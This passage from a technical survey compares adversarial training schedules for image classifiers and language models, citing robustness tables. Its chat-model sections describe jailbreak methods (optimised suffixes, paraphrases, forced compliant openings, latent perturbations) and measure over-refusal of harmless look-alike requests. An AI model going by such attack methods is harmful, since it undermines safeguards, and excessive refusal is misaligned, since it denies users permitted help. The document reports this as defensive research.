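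With $\beta=6$, raising the temperature from 1 to 5 improved clean accuracy by 1.8 points and accuracy under PGD by 3.4, which fits the claim that a small network needs easier labels. At the same $\beta$, starting from random parameters instead of the clean network lowered both accuracies by about one point. The clean model therefore helped more as a source of well-chosen labels than as a starting point in this experiment.

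## Robustness to attacks not used in training

Most robust accuracies reported for clean and adversarial schedules come from attacks that search the same set of changes as the training attack. A real attacker can go outside that set by making larger changes, limiting them in a different way, or warping and recolouring the image. Accuracy can differ greatly between these tests, so it matters which kind of "unseen" attack a result refers to.

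### Different meanings of "unseen"

The table lists the ways in which a test can differ from the training attack, for a model trained with ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Difference | Example | Relation to the changes used in training |
|---|---|---|
| More steps | 1,000 steps at 8/255 | the same set of changes, searched more thoroughly |
| Larger limit | ten steps at 16/255 | a larger set that contains the original one |
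| Another distance measure | Euclidean length of the whole change at most 0.5 | a set that partly overlaps with the original one |
| Changes that no simple distance captures | spatial warping, recolouring | mostly outside the original set |
| Natural corruption | blur, fog, noise | mostly outside the original set, and no attacker looks for the worst case |

An attack with more steps but the same perturbation limit is unseen only in a weak sense. It tests whether the measured robustness was real, and the networks that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step attacks largely failed. Raising the limit tests how quickly robustness declines beyond the training range, which accuracy at the training limit does not show. Two MNIST models in the delayed-training experiments had nearly equal accuracy at a limit of 0.3, but their accuracy differed by 49 percentage points at 0.36.

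An attacker who can change each colour value by up to 8/255 and an attacker with a Euclidean limit can each make changes that the other cannot. If all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, the whole change has a Euclidean length of $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072}\approx1.74$, more than three times the common Euclidean limit of 0.5. An attacker with that Euclidean limit can change a single colour value by 0.5, or about 128/255.

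Spatial warping moves pixels by small distances. Shifting an edge between black and white areas by one pixel can change pixel values along the edge by the full 255/255, although the picture looks almost the same. Recolouring applies one colour function to the whole image, so a given shade of green becomes the same new shade everywhere.

A model's robust accuracy against one set of image changes is a guaranteed minimum only for subsets of that set. The training objective does not constrain the model's output on images outside the set, so any robustness there depends on how the network generalises.

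### One training attack and twelve test attacks

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) used CIFAR-10 to measure how well robustness generalises to attacks not used in training. They trained two WideResNet-28-10 networks with ten-step PGD, one with a Euclidean limit of 0.5 and the other with a limit of 8/255 on each colour value, and tested both against twelve attacks. The snow, pixelation, JPEG, elastic and glitch attacks below apply each effect in the way that most increases the model's error.

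| Test | Trained with the Euclidean limit | Trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.08% | 85.53% |
| Euclidean length 0.5 | 70.02% | 59.36% |
| 8/255 per value | 29.38% | 50.98% |
| Spatial warping | 0.79% | 6.34% |
| Recolouring | 33.69% | 56.27% |
| Snow | 24.59% | 36.79% |
| Pixelation | 14.99% | 20.57% |
| JPEG | 64.22% | 54.02% |
| Elastic distortion | 45.13% | 51.00% |
| Glitch | 80.30% | 75.94% |
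| Average over all twelve attacks | 44.25% | 48.66% |
| Correct under every attack | 0.10% | 1.31% |

The network trained at 8/255 did better under eight of the twelve attacks, including recolouring, where it led by almost 23 points. It did about 10 points worse under the JPEG attack. Both networks failed almost completely against warping, and almost no image was classified correctly under all twelve attacks. An average near 50% is therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker who can choose the method.

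Comparisons between rows need care because the researchers set the strength of each attack separately. High accuracy under the glitch attack, for instance, may only reflect a mild limit on that attack. Comparisons between columns are more reliable but still noisy. For example, a WideResNet-28-10 trained at 8/255 in a separate experiment reached 14.87% accuracy under warping instead of 6.34%, with almost the same clean accuracy.

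The data set also affects whether one kind of robustness carries over to another, so a result from one set of images may not hold for others. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-18 trained at 8/255 had 61.32% accuracy under warping, while one trained with a Euclidean limit of 1 had 10.65%.

### Changing the adversarial share

Tests on natural corruptions provide the most detailed evidence on whether the share of adversarial examples affects performance outside the training attack. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C over 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. For each method, they tried several perturbation limits and kept the best.

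| Training | Clean accuracy | CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| AdvProp | 94.7% | 82.9% |
| Adversarial only, limit on each value | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| Adversarial only, Euclidean limit | 93.6% | 83.4% |

AdvProp uses separate normalisation layers for clean and adversarial images. It beat fully adversarial training by 0.2 points on corrupted images and 1.4 points on clean ones, but took up to 50% longer to train. When Kireev and colleagues varied the share of adversarial images in ordinary training, accuracy on corrupted images was similar at shares of 75% and 100%, and lower at 25% and 50%.

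The perturbation limit had a much larger effect. The best limit was 1/255 per colour value. At 8/255, the usual setting for robustness against attacks, accuracy on corrupted images fell to 73.8%, slightly below the accuracy from clean training. Kireev and colleagues explain that a large limit lowers clean accuracy, which also lowers accuracy on corrupted images. The gain from Generalist++ on corrupted images likewise seemed to come mostly from better classification in general.

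These results do not carry over to attacks, since a model trained at 1/255 can do well on fog and blur and still fail against an attacker with a limit of 8/255. The gains on corrupted images also nearly vanished on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy on those images was 47.5% after clean training, 47.7% after adversarial training with the limit on each value, and 48.4% with the Euclidean limit.

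Clean images in a batch do help when the other images contain random noise. A network trained only on images with Gaussian noise reached 80.5% on CIFAR-10-C, while one trained with noise on half of its images reached 85.0% and also had higher clean accuracy. CIFAR-10-C includes Gaussian noise, which somewhat inflates both scores, but the gap between them is still informative. In 3,072 dimensions, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ nearly always has a Euclidean length close to $\sigma\sqrt{3072}$. For $\sigma=0.05$ this is 2.77, and almost every noisy image lies between about 2.66 and 2.88 from its original. A network trained only on such images therefore gets almost no training on smaller changes, and Kireev and colleagues found that its loss was higher both below and above the training noise level.

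Adversarial training did not have this problem. The researchers suggest that its perturbations may be small enough for the network to generalise to the images in between, as the best Euclidean limit was only 0.1. Clean images thus help by filling a gap in the range of training perturbations, and adversarial training left no such gap in these experiments.

### Half clean and half adversarial training

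Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2021), in *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond*, reduce the cost of adversarial training by using only part of the data. Every few epochs, their program attacks all the training images and selects a weighted subset, called a coreset, whose combined gradient is close to that of the full set:

$$\min_{S,\gamma}\Big\lVert\sum_{i\in V}g_i-\sum_{j\in S}\gamma_j g_j\Big\rVert$$

Here $V$ is the full training set, $g_i$ is the gradient for the adversarial version of image $i$, $S$ is the coreset and $\gamma_j$ are the weights. Training then continues on adversarial versions of the coreset images. A half-and-half variant also trains on the remaining images, unaltered.

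The table shows averages over five runs with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. CRAIG and GradMatch are two ways of selecting the coreset, which held half the images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 50-step PGD, 8/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images, adversarial | 83.14% | 41.39% | 293 |
| CRAIG coreset only | 80.36% | 45.07% | 148 |
| CRAIG, half and half | 84.43% | 39.83% | 152 |
| GradMatch coreset only | 80.67% | 45.23% | 148 |
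| GradMatch, half and half | 84.31% | 40.05% | 153 |

Adding the clean half raised clean accuracy by about four points and lowered robust accuracy by about five. The half-and-half variant took roughly half as long as full adversarial training, with clean accuracy a little over one point higher and robust accuracy about one and a half points lower. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested this variant only with PGD at the perturbation limit used in training. If clean and adversarial images shared batches, AutoAttack might give a much lower robust accuracy, as it did for Zhang and colleagues' mixed batches.

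Perceptual adversarial training limits how much an attacker can change an image by using LPIPS, which compares the features a neural network computes from the original and changed images. A ResNet-50 trained this way on CIFAR-10 averaged 48.04% accuracy under four unseen attacks: a Euclidean attack, one limited to 8/255 per pixel, warping and recolouring. It averaged only 15.32% under two attacks of the kind used in training. A model can therefore resist an unseen attack better than a familiar one if the unseen attack has a milder limit.

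An average over attacks can also hide large changes. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, training on a coreset instead of all images barely changed the average accuracy over five unseen attacks, which went from 53.23% to 53.05%. But accuracy rose from 19.29% to 37.47% under warping and fell from 57.37% to 51.54% under the Euclidean attack.

### Rejecting images when the model is uncertain

*Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) approaches unseen attacks by letting the classifier reject an image. Instead of teaching the model to label every adversarial example correctly, the method teaches it to be uncertain about them. Training mixes clean and adversarial images. The clean ones keep their usual labels, and the adversarial ones receive a blend of the true label and a uniform distribution:

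$$\tilde y=\lambda(\delta)\,y+(1-\lambda(\delta))\,u$$

With ten classes, $u$ gives each class a probability of 10%. The weight $\lambda(\delta)$ is 1 for an unaltered image and falls to 0 at the perturbation limit. The target for a frog image with a full-size perturbation is therefore 10% for every class, including "frog". This $\lambda$ applies to the label of a single image and is not the adversarial share.

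At test time, the classifier rejects any image whose highest class probability is below a threshold. Low confidence is meant to extend beyond the perturbation limit used in training. Training a network to label images correctly under perturbations up to 8/255 doesn't establish how it will behave at 16/255, but if it is trained to become less certain as images move away from the data, it may stay uncertain beyond the training limit.

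The paper reports that training on perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel value improved robustness to larger perturbations of the same kind, and to perturbations limited instead by their Euclidean size, the sum of the absolute changes or the number of changed pixels. Robustness also improved on corrupted images, attacks that alter only a frame around the image, and "distal" examples, which resemble no real image but are built to produce a confident prediction. The paper reports higher accuracy than with adversarial training.

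The evaluation was thorough for its time, with seven attacks, up to 5,000 steps and up to 50 random starts. The researchers also changed the attacks to maximise the model's confidence. Ordinary PGD might stop at an image that the model classifies as a truck with 40% probability, which the threshold would reject. An attacker who knows about the threshold looks for one it classifies as a truck with 95% probability.

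However, the paper measures robust error after rejection, which is not comparable with ordinary robust accuracy. Suppose that, out of 100 attacked images, a model labels 30 correctly, 20 wrongly with high confidence and 50 wrongly with low confidence. Its ordinary robust accuracy is 30%, with 70 errors. If a confidence threshold rejects the 50 low-confidence images, only 20 errors remain. Rejection is useful if a person can examine the rejected images, but much less useful if the system must act at once. An attacker who only wants to prevent correct labels still succeeds on 70 images, because a rejected image gets no label.

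This method trains on clean and adversarial images together, but its results do not isolate the effect of mixing them. The design also depends on the changed labels and the option to reject, which could account for the whole improvement.

### Training on one attack after another

Dai and colleagues also studied the case where a developer learns about attacks one at a time. In their main method, continual robust training, a network trains for 100 epochs on one attack, then fine-tunes for 10 or 25 epochs whenever a new attack appears. The fine-tuning alternates between attacks rather than between clean and adversarial data, but it still shows how quickly a later phase can undo the effects of an earlier one.

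The next table shows the results of fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255, with 25 epochs in each phase. Accuracy at 8/255 is measured with AutoAttack, and "both" counts an image only if the model labels it correctly under both attacks. None of these networks were trained on recolouring.

| Training after the first phase | Clean | 8/255 | Warping | Both | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
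| None | 85.93% | 51.44% | 14.87% | at most 14.87% | 62.48% |
| Warping only | 79.85% | 31.34% | 54.86% | 29.01% | 58.69% |
| The worse of the two attacks for each image | 81.99% | 44.32% | 57.80% | 41.98% | 66.25% |
| One attack per batch, chosen by error rate | 83.55% | 45.12% | 53.25% | 39.43% | 66.44% |

Fine-tuning on warping alone raised accuracy under warping by 40 points but lowered accuracy at 8/255 by 20. Nearly all of that drop occurred in the first ten epochs, by the end of which accuracy at 8/255 was 31.14%, even though the learning rate in this phase was only 0.001.

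Returning to the first attack during fine-tuning largely solves the problem. One approach computes both attacks for every image and trains on the one with the higher loss. This preserved 44.32% accuracy at 8/255 and gave the best result under warping. The last approach in the table saves time by using only one attack per batch, choosing each attack in proportion to its recent error rate. With error rates of 60% and 40%, for example, it picks the first attack for 60% of batches. Ten epochs took 2.3 hours, compared with 4.0 hours for computing both attacks.

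Forgetting was even stronger in another sequence, which began with Euclidean perturbations. After a phase of training on warping, the CIFAR-10 network had 54.50% accuracy under warping. Ten epochs of training only at 8/255 then cut this to 11.17%. On ImageNette, though, the same step raised accuracy under warping from 68.31% to 73.10%, so training on a new attack does not always reduce robustness to an earlier one.

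The first attack can leave a lasting effect even when the last phase includes every attack. Dai and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks on the same four attacks in two orders, and both runs ended with 25 epochs on the worst of the four attacks for each image. Accuracy under all four was 36.87% when training began with the attack limited in Euclidean distance and 41.19% when it began with the attack limited to 8/255 per pixel. The two runs also differ in how much training each attack gets. The first attack gets 100 epochs to itself, and each later phase covers all the attacks introduced so far, so earlier attacks also get more fine-tuning.

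These experiments tentatively suggest that, in clean and adversarial schedules, a long final phase with only one kind of data is risky, and that including some of the earlier data protects what the network has learned. But clean images differ from warped ones because they belong to every attacker's set of allowed images, while warped images mostly lie outside the set for 8/255. The experiments don't show whether a clean phase would therefore conflict less with adversarial training than warping does, or would erase robustness faster because it contains no attack.

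### A penalty on changes in the logits

Dai and colleagues reduce forgetting with a penalty called adversarial $\ell_2$ regularisation. For each image $x_i$, the program searches the allowed set $C(x_i)$ for the altered image that moves the logits $h$ furthest, and adds the average distance to the training loss:

$$R=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{x'\in C(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

It resembles adversarial logit pairing, but it uses the distance instead of the squared distance and runs a separate one-step search for the largest movement.

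The motivation is a bound on how much the average losses $L_1$ and $L_2$ under two attacks can differ. Let $s_1(x)$ and $s_2(x)$ be the furthest that each attack can move the logits for image $x$. With probability at least $1-\rho$ over a sample of $n$ images,

$$L_1-L_2\;\le\;\frac{M_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(s_1(x_i)+s_2(x_i)\big)+M_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}$$

where $M_1$ limits how fast the loss changes with the logits and $M_2$ is the largest possible loss. The proof uses the fact that two altered versions of an image can be no further apart than the sum of their distances from the original.

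The bound is a reason to try the penalty but not a guarantee. Training on the first attack reduces only $s_1$, and $s_2$ can stay large for an attack that nobody has thought of. The bound is also loose. For cross-entropy, $M_1$ is $\sqrt2$, so average movements of 1 and 3 allow a difference of about 5.7, while guessing uniformly among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. The bound does not directly cover accuracy, which jumps when the predicted class changes.

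On CIFAR-10, adding the penalty to training at 8/255 raised accuracy under warping, which the network had not yet been trained on, from 14.87% to 34.78%. Accuracy at 8/255 was practically unchanged at 51.49%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.75 points. The researchers then fine-tuned this network for ten epochs with the penalty, choosing one attack per batch by error rate. Accuracy under both attacks reached 44.47%, compared with 39.69% for the same procedure without the penalty. The benefit was smaller on ImageNette and generally absent on CIFAR-100.

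The gains under warping need a harder test. Dai and colleagues used AutoAttack for the distance-based limits but a single 20-step attack for warping. A penalty that flattens the logits can also weaken the gradients that such an attack follows, and adversarial logit pairing looked robust until longer attacks broke it. Testing with more steps, several random starts and an attack that does not use gradients would show whether the gains are real.

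### The schedule compared with the training attack

In the Generalist++ experiments, adding a clean learner to PGD training at 8/255 raised accuracy by only 1.1 points under AutoAttack with a Euclidean limit of 128/255. Adding a learner trained on Euclidean perturbations raised it by 8.1 points, but training then included the type of perturbation used in the test.

Results on other tests also suggest that the schedule matters less than the choice of training perturbations. Delaying adversarial training hardly changed most networks' CIFAR-10 accuracy at perturbation limits not used in training, and the perturbation limit affected accuracy on corrupted images far more than AdvProp's addition of clean images did. The choice between two training attacks changed accuracy under recolouring by 23 points, and fine-tuning with warped images raised accuracy under warping by about 40 points. A plausible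 reason is that a clean image contains no information about how an attacker might warp or recolour it, so rearranging clean and adversarial epochs adds no new kind of change to the training data.

A developer who expects a particular attack should therefore include it in training before adjusting the schedule. For unforeseen attacks, the logit penalty is more promising than the schedule, at least on CIFAR-10. However, neither Dai and colleagues nor Dolatabadi and colleagues tested a schedule combining clean and adversarial training against warping or recolouring, so its effect on robustness to those attacks is only inferred. A proper test would need several runs per schedule, because two similar networks trained at 8/255 with the same schedule differed by 8.5 points under warping.

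## Schedules for language models

Clean and adversarial data both take a different form for language models than for image models. Text classifiers, such as models that decide whether a film review is positive, are closest to the image case. The attacker replaces or adds words without changing the correct label. But a word cannot be changed slightly, as a pixel can be changed by 1/255. If each of ten words has four possible synonyms, the attacker has to search by trial among $5^{10}-1$, or about 9.8 million, altered texts. Some methods avoid this search by perturbing the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, where gradient attacks such as PGD work as usual.

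Chat models differ more, because their adversarial data are harmful requests that the model should refuse, combined with either added attack text or perturbed internal representations. Their clean data are ordinary tasks and harmless requests, which the model should answer. Clean performance therefore includes both the quality of the model's work and its over-refusal rate, which is how often it refuses harmless requests.

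In image training, a low worst-case loss guarantees a low clean loss. The same is not true of chat models, because a harmless request is not an altered version of a harmful one. For example, a chat model that refuses everything resists every attack but is useless for harmless requests.

### Clean epochs before adversarial text

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, fine-tuned the pretrained transformers BERT and RoBERTa for one clean epoch and three adversarial ones. Before each adversarial epoch, they attacked training texts until the successful attacks amounted to 20% of the training set. They then trained on the full clean set plus the altered texts. If every text has equal weight, the adversarial share is one sixth (0.2/1.2).

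Adversarial training on images usually computes new attacks for every batch. Text attacks are too slow for that, partly because they use additional neural networks, for example to check that a sentence has kept its meaning. Yoo and Qi's attack, A2T, uses gradients to find the most important words and replaces them with synonyms. A2T took 5,988 seconds to attack 1,000 film reviews, about a third of the time taken by an earlier attack, TextFooler. At that speed, attacking 4,000 reviews, or 20% of their IMDB training set, would take 6.7 hours on the same hardware.

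The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT after clean training and after A2T training. IMDB and MR contain film reviews, Yelp contains business reviews, and SNLI contains sentence pairs for judging whether one sentence follows from the other.

| Test | IMDB | MR | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T, used in training | 42.9% → 12.7% | 20.9% → 13.2% | 25.4% → 11.5% | 53.3% → 15.6% |
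| TextFooler | 85.0% → 66.0% | 91.6% → 90.6% | 55.9% → 57.9% | 97.5% → 92.2% |
| BAE | 60.5% → 46.7% | 52.6% → 51.5% | 37.8% → 34.4% | 76.7% → 75.9% |
| PWWS | 87.5% → 70.9% | 82.1% → 80.4% | 67.9% → 65.4% | 98.5% → 97.5% |
| PSO | 43.8% → 16.5% | 81.6% → 73.2% | 40.3% → 26.4% | 92.1% → 89.1% |
| Clean accuracy | 93.97% → 94.49% | 85.40% → 85.61% | 96.34% → 96.68% | 90.29% → 90.16% |

Clean accuracy hardly changed, and robustness to the training attack improved greatly. Robustness to the other attacks improved clearly on IMDB, but often by only a point or two on the other datasets. All five attacks replace words, so the tests cover a narrow range of changes.

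A variant of the attack that used a language model to choose replacements lowered clean accuracy by up to 3.0 points. Yoo and Qi suggest that such replacements can change a text's meaning, making the original label wrong. Image changes of 8/255 rarely cause this problem.

Yoo and Qi varied the number of adversarial texts on IMDB from none to one for every clean text. The most robust model used 20% as many adversarial texts as clean ones, but the exact number mattered little. With equal weights, the adversarial share in this range is at most one half, and the largest changes in Xie and Yuille's ImageNet experiments came above that point. Yoo and Qi also began every adversarial run with the same clean epoch, so their experiments didn't measure what that epoch contributed.

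### Standard pretraining, then adversarial pretraining

Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, applied the delayed switch to pretraining, in which BERT learns from unlabelled text by predicting hidden words. They trained on English Wikipedia for one million updates and added an adversarial term for the second half:

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\alpha\max_{\delta}\,\ell\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)$$

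Here $x$ stands for the word embeddings, $f(x)$ for the model's prediction and $y$ for the hidden word. The second term penalises a change in the prediction rather than a wrong prediction, because several words may fit the same gap. A single gradient step finds $\delta$, and $\alpha$ is 10. Every update includes the clean loss, so this schedule goes from clean to mixed training, like Yoo and Qi's.

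An adversarial update takes longer than an ordinary one. Liu and colleagues therefore also trained a standard model for 1.6 million updates, which took about as long as the adversarial run.

| Test | Standard, 1 million updates | Standard, 1.6 million updates | Adversarial in the second half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 1.1, answering questions (F1 score) | 88.5 | 89.6 | 90.8 |
| MNLI, inference (accuracy) | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.8% |
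| Adversarial SQuAD (F1 score) | 54.0 | 56.2 | 60.4 |
| ANLI, difficult inference (accuracy) | 47.4% | 47.8% | 50.1% |

The adversarial phase improved results on both ordinary and difficult tests, even compared with the longer standard run. It also improved RoBERTa, which had already trained on far more text. Another 100,000 standard updates raised RoBERTa's MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while 100,000 adversarial updates raised it to 90.9%.

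These results provide little evidence about resistance to an active attacker, because the difficult tests are fixed sets of questions and nobody searched for inputs that would fool the finished model. The perturbation limit was also tiny, at 0.00001 for each number in an embedding, so the method may work mainly by making predictions smoother. Liu and colleagues tested only one switch point, halfway through pretraining, so we can't tell from their results whether an earlier or later switch would do better.

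### Forgetting during adversarial fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a pretrained language model on adversarial text is also a late switch, and the model can lose some of what it learned before. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Pre-Trained Language Models Be Fine-Tuned Towards Adversarial Robustness?*, measured how far the parameters moved from their pretrained values on IMDB. The distance kept growing during adversarial fine-tuning, and it was larger when the loss gave robustness more weight. They attribute this to catastrophic forgetting of general language features learned in pretraining.

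Their method, RIFT, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model. For each batch of $N$ texts from one class, the frozen copy computes features $t_i$ from the clean texts, and the model in training computes features $\hat s_i$ from the adversarial versions. An additional loss checks whether each $\hat s_i$ can be matched to its own clean text:

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{e^{f(\hat s_i,t_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{f(\hat s_i,t_j)}}$$

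The function $f$ scores the similarity of two sets of features. With four texts and equal scores, the loss is $\ln4\approx1.39$. If each correct pair scores 3 higher than the others, the loss falls to 0.14. Clean text thus influences every adversarial update through the pretrained model's features.

On IMDB, the additional loss raised BERT's accuracy from 74.8% to 77.2% under a genetic synonym attack and from 68.3% to 70.1% under PWWS. Clean accuracy rose from 78.1% to 78.3%. A simpler method, which penalised the distance between the new and the pretrained parameters, lowered accuracy under the genetic attack to 73.9%. Preserving the features therefore seems more useful than keeping the parameters close to their pretrained values.

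Dong and colleagues' model had a clean accuracy of about 78%, far below the 94.49% of Yoo and Qi's adversarially trained BERT on IMDB reviews. But it kept about 70% accuracy under PWWS, an attack that succeeded in 70.9% of attempts against Yoo and Qi's model. The figures are not directly comparable, because the permitted synonyms and other settings differ. They do suggest that the small loss of clean accuracy in Yoo and Qi's experiments was partly due to milder training, and that text classifiers, like image models, lose clean accuracy as they become more robust.

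### Repeated rounds against universal triggers

One result seems to contradict the case for keeping clean data. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied short phrases that change a classifier's prediction when placed in front of almost any text. They used the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which has 8,544 training sentences and 1,101 development sentences from film reviews. They name the earlier public code they built their experiments on, but not the classifier's architecture.

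Training starts with the original data. In each later round, the program searches for new triggers against the current model, puts triggers from its collection in front of training sentences, and fine-tunes the model for up to five epochs. The final runs had 100 rounds and took about two hours. The table shows accuracy on negative reviews with triggers added to make them look positive.

| Training data after the first phase | Original development set | With triggers |
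|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.47% | 3.04% |
| Original data plus triggers on 60% of it | 78.74% | 32.94% |
| Original data plus triggers on all of it | 78.03% | 32.94% |
| Triggered data only | 83.88% | 48.83% |

Training on adversarial data alone gave the highest clean and robust accuracy. The higher robust accuracy agrees with the image results, but in Xie and Yuille's experiments, dropping the clean images greatly lowered clean accuracy.

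The likely reason is that a trigger leaves the original sentence intact. "Adversarial only" training still shows the classifier every word of every clean review, with a few extra words in front, so it removes much less clean information than the name suggests. A PGD attack on an image, by contrast, can alter every pixel value, so the network never sees the original. The classifier had also already trained on clean data before the trigger experiment.

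The gain in clean accuracy is too small to be reliable. All the accuracies in the table are multiples of 1/428, which means the test used 428 reviews and the trained model classified six more of them correctly than the starting model. The paper lists 89.25% clean accuracy for another classifier on the same kind of test, so two starting models differed by more than the supposed gain. Arockiaraj and colleagues also report considerable fluctuation from round to round and some randomness in training and evaluation, which they suggest may come from the small data set.

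The test also used only negative reviews, so a classifier that simply predicted "negative" more often would improve on both measures, and its errors on positive reviews would not appear in the table. A test on both classes with several random seeds would show whether the advantage of training on adversarial data alone is real.

### Harmless data in chat-model training

Recent methods for chat models use both harmless and harmful data throughout training, but combine the two in different ways. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) fixes the ratio in its training set at two harmless requests for every harmful one, so the harmful share is one third if all examples have equal weight. The harmless requests are ordinary questions.

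Training on ordinary questions may not prevent over-refusal, since the hardest cases are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" a computer process. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) combines 5,000 harmful requests with 4,500 ordinary ones and 200 such look-alikes, only 2% of the data, from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal. Harmless requests have a separate loss term, whose weight sets the balance between safety and usefulness. A model trained this way needs a different test for over-refusal, because it has already seen many of the XSTest prompts.

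*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses harmless requests with the role-play and hypothetical framing typical of attacks. The program samples four responses to each request from the model and keeps the request if at least one response is not a refusal. That response becomes the training answer. An 8-billion-parameter model refused 17.5% of the time, and 91% of the requests passed this filter. If refusals were independent, 99.9% would have passed, so refusals must be concentrated on certain requests. The filter therefore discards the requests that the model refuses most consistently. Taking answers from another model could allow those requests to be kept.

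Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, perturb the model's internal representations. They compare representations of harmful and harmless requests and compute the average difference $D$, then select the coordinates $M$ in which this difference is most consistent. During training, they change the representation $H$ of a harmful request to

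$$\hat H=H-\lambda\,M\odot D$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the attack and $\odot$ multiplies the entries one by one. This makes the harmful request look more like a harmless one inside the network. The model learns to refuse it anyway, while a separately weighted loss maintains its performance on general text.

A simplified example shows how this can cause over-refusal. Suppose a model represents each request as one number, with harmful requests at 1, ordinary requests at 0 and a harmless look-alike at 0.4. An attack that subtracts 0.7 moves a harmful request to 0.3. If the model learns to refuse everything from 0.3 upwards, it will also refuse the look-alike. Real representations have many coordinates, so a model may find another way to separate attacked harmful requests from look-alikes.

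Yi and colleagues try to correct the problem at test time. A linear classifier detects look-alikes, and the program moves their representations just far enough towards those of ordinary requests. They say this leaves harmful requests alone. However, they train the classifier only to distinguish look-alikes from ordinary requests, so it could mistake a harmful request for a look-alike and make the model less likely to refuse it.

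### A frozen copy as the source of clean targets

Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, use the model's own earlier behaviour as the target for both kinds of data. Training proceeds in iterations, each with a new pool of attacks against the current model. At the start of an iteration, the program makes a frozen copy, the teacher. The model in training, the student, responds to a harmful request with attack text, while the teacher receives the request without it and usually refuses. For each position in the student's response, the loss compares the student's probabilities $p$ for the next word piece with the teacher's probabilities $q$:

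$$\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Suppose there are only two continuations, "comply" and "refuse". If the student gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and the teacher 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is about 1.36. The average over responses that a separate judge marks as harmful forms the adversarial loss $\mathcal L_h$. Each update also includes eight harmless prompts, for which student and teacher receive the same input. Their loss $\mathcal L_b$ enters the total with its own weight:

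$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_h+\lambda_b\,\mathcal L_b$$

Unlike the clean loss in image training, the clean term $\mathcal L_b$ is zero at the start of each iteration, because the student and teacher are identical. It has no effect until the adversarial updates have changed the student's answers to harmless prompts. The next iteration uses the changed student as its teacher, so small increases in over-refusal could accumulate over several iterations.

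Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that, on two models, fewer attacks succeeded after self-distillation than after an earlier method, distributional adversarial training (DAT). Multiple-choice accuracy fell little, but some over-refusal remained. They also forced a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters to begin its answer with words from a compliant response. After DAT, which trains on fixed refusal texts, the model was much less likely to refuse from that point. After self-distillation, it refused or deflected more often than after DAT for every length of forced opening, probably because the self-distillation loss also covers responses that have already begun to comply.

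### Over-refusal and held-out attacks

*MixAT* (2025) provides the clearest comparison of over-refusal and robustness to different attacks. Its loss has one term that makes harmful answers less likely, one that makes safe answers more likely, and one for ordinary tasks. The method paraphrases harmful requests and then perturbs their embeddings. Its mixing parameter sets how often the perturbation starts from a paraphrase instead of the original request, which changes the mix of attacks but not the share of training that is adversarial.

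The table shows results for Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and the XSTest column shows how often the model answered harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The remaining columns show how often attacks succeeded. The suffix attack adds an optimised string of text to the end of a request, and the last column counts a harmful request if any of the tested attacks succeeded on it.

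| Training attack | MMLU | XSTest | Paraphrase | Suffix | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2% | 98.8% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Suffixes (R2D2) | 56.1% | 33.6% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| Embedding changes (CAT) | 54.8% | 50.8% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
| Paraphrases only | 56.4% | 94.0% | 2.5% | 55.0% | 77.5% |
| Paraphrases and embedding changes (MixAT) | 55.8% | 74.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
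| MixAT with suffixes | 55.9% | 56.4% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |

Ordinary task scores don't reflect most of the performance lost on clean prompts. MixAT lowered MMLU accuracy by only 0.4 points, but the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered, which resemble harmful ones, fell by almost 25 points. Adding suffix attacks to the training made the model more robust but lowered its XSTest score by another 17.6 points. With Llama 3 8B, MixAT reduced the XSTest score from 98.0% to 40.0%.

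Robustness also depended strongly on the attacks used in training. The model trained on suffixes resisted them completely but failed against 65.0% of paraphrases, while the model trained only on paraphrases was vulnerable to suffixes. MixAT did well against suffixes without training on them, so some robustness can carry over to a new type of attack. The rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which is consistent with a test of only 40 harmful requests, so small differences mean little.

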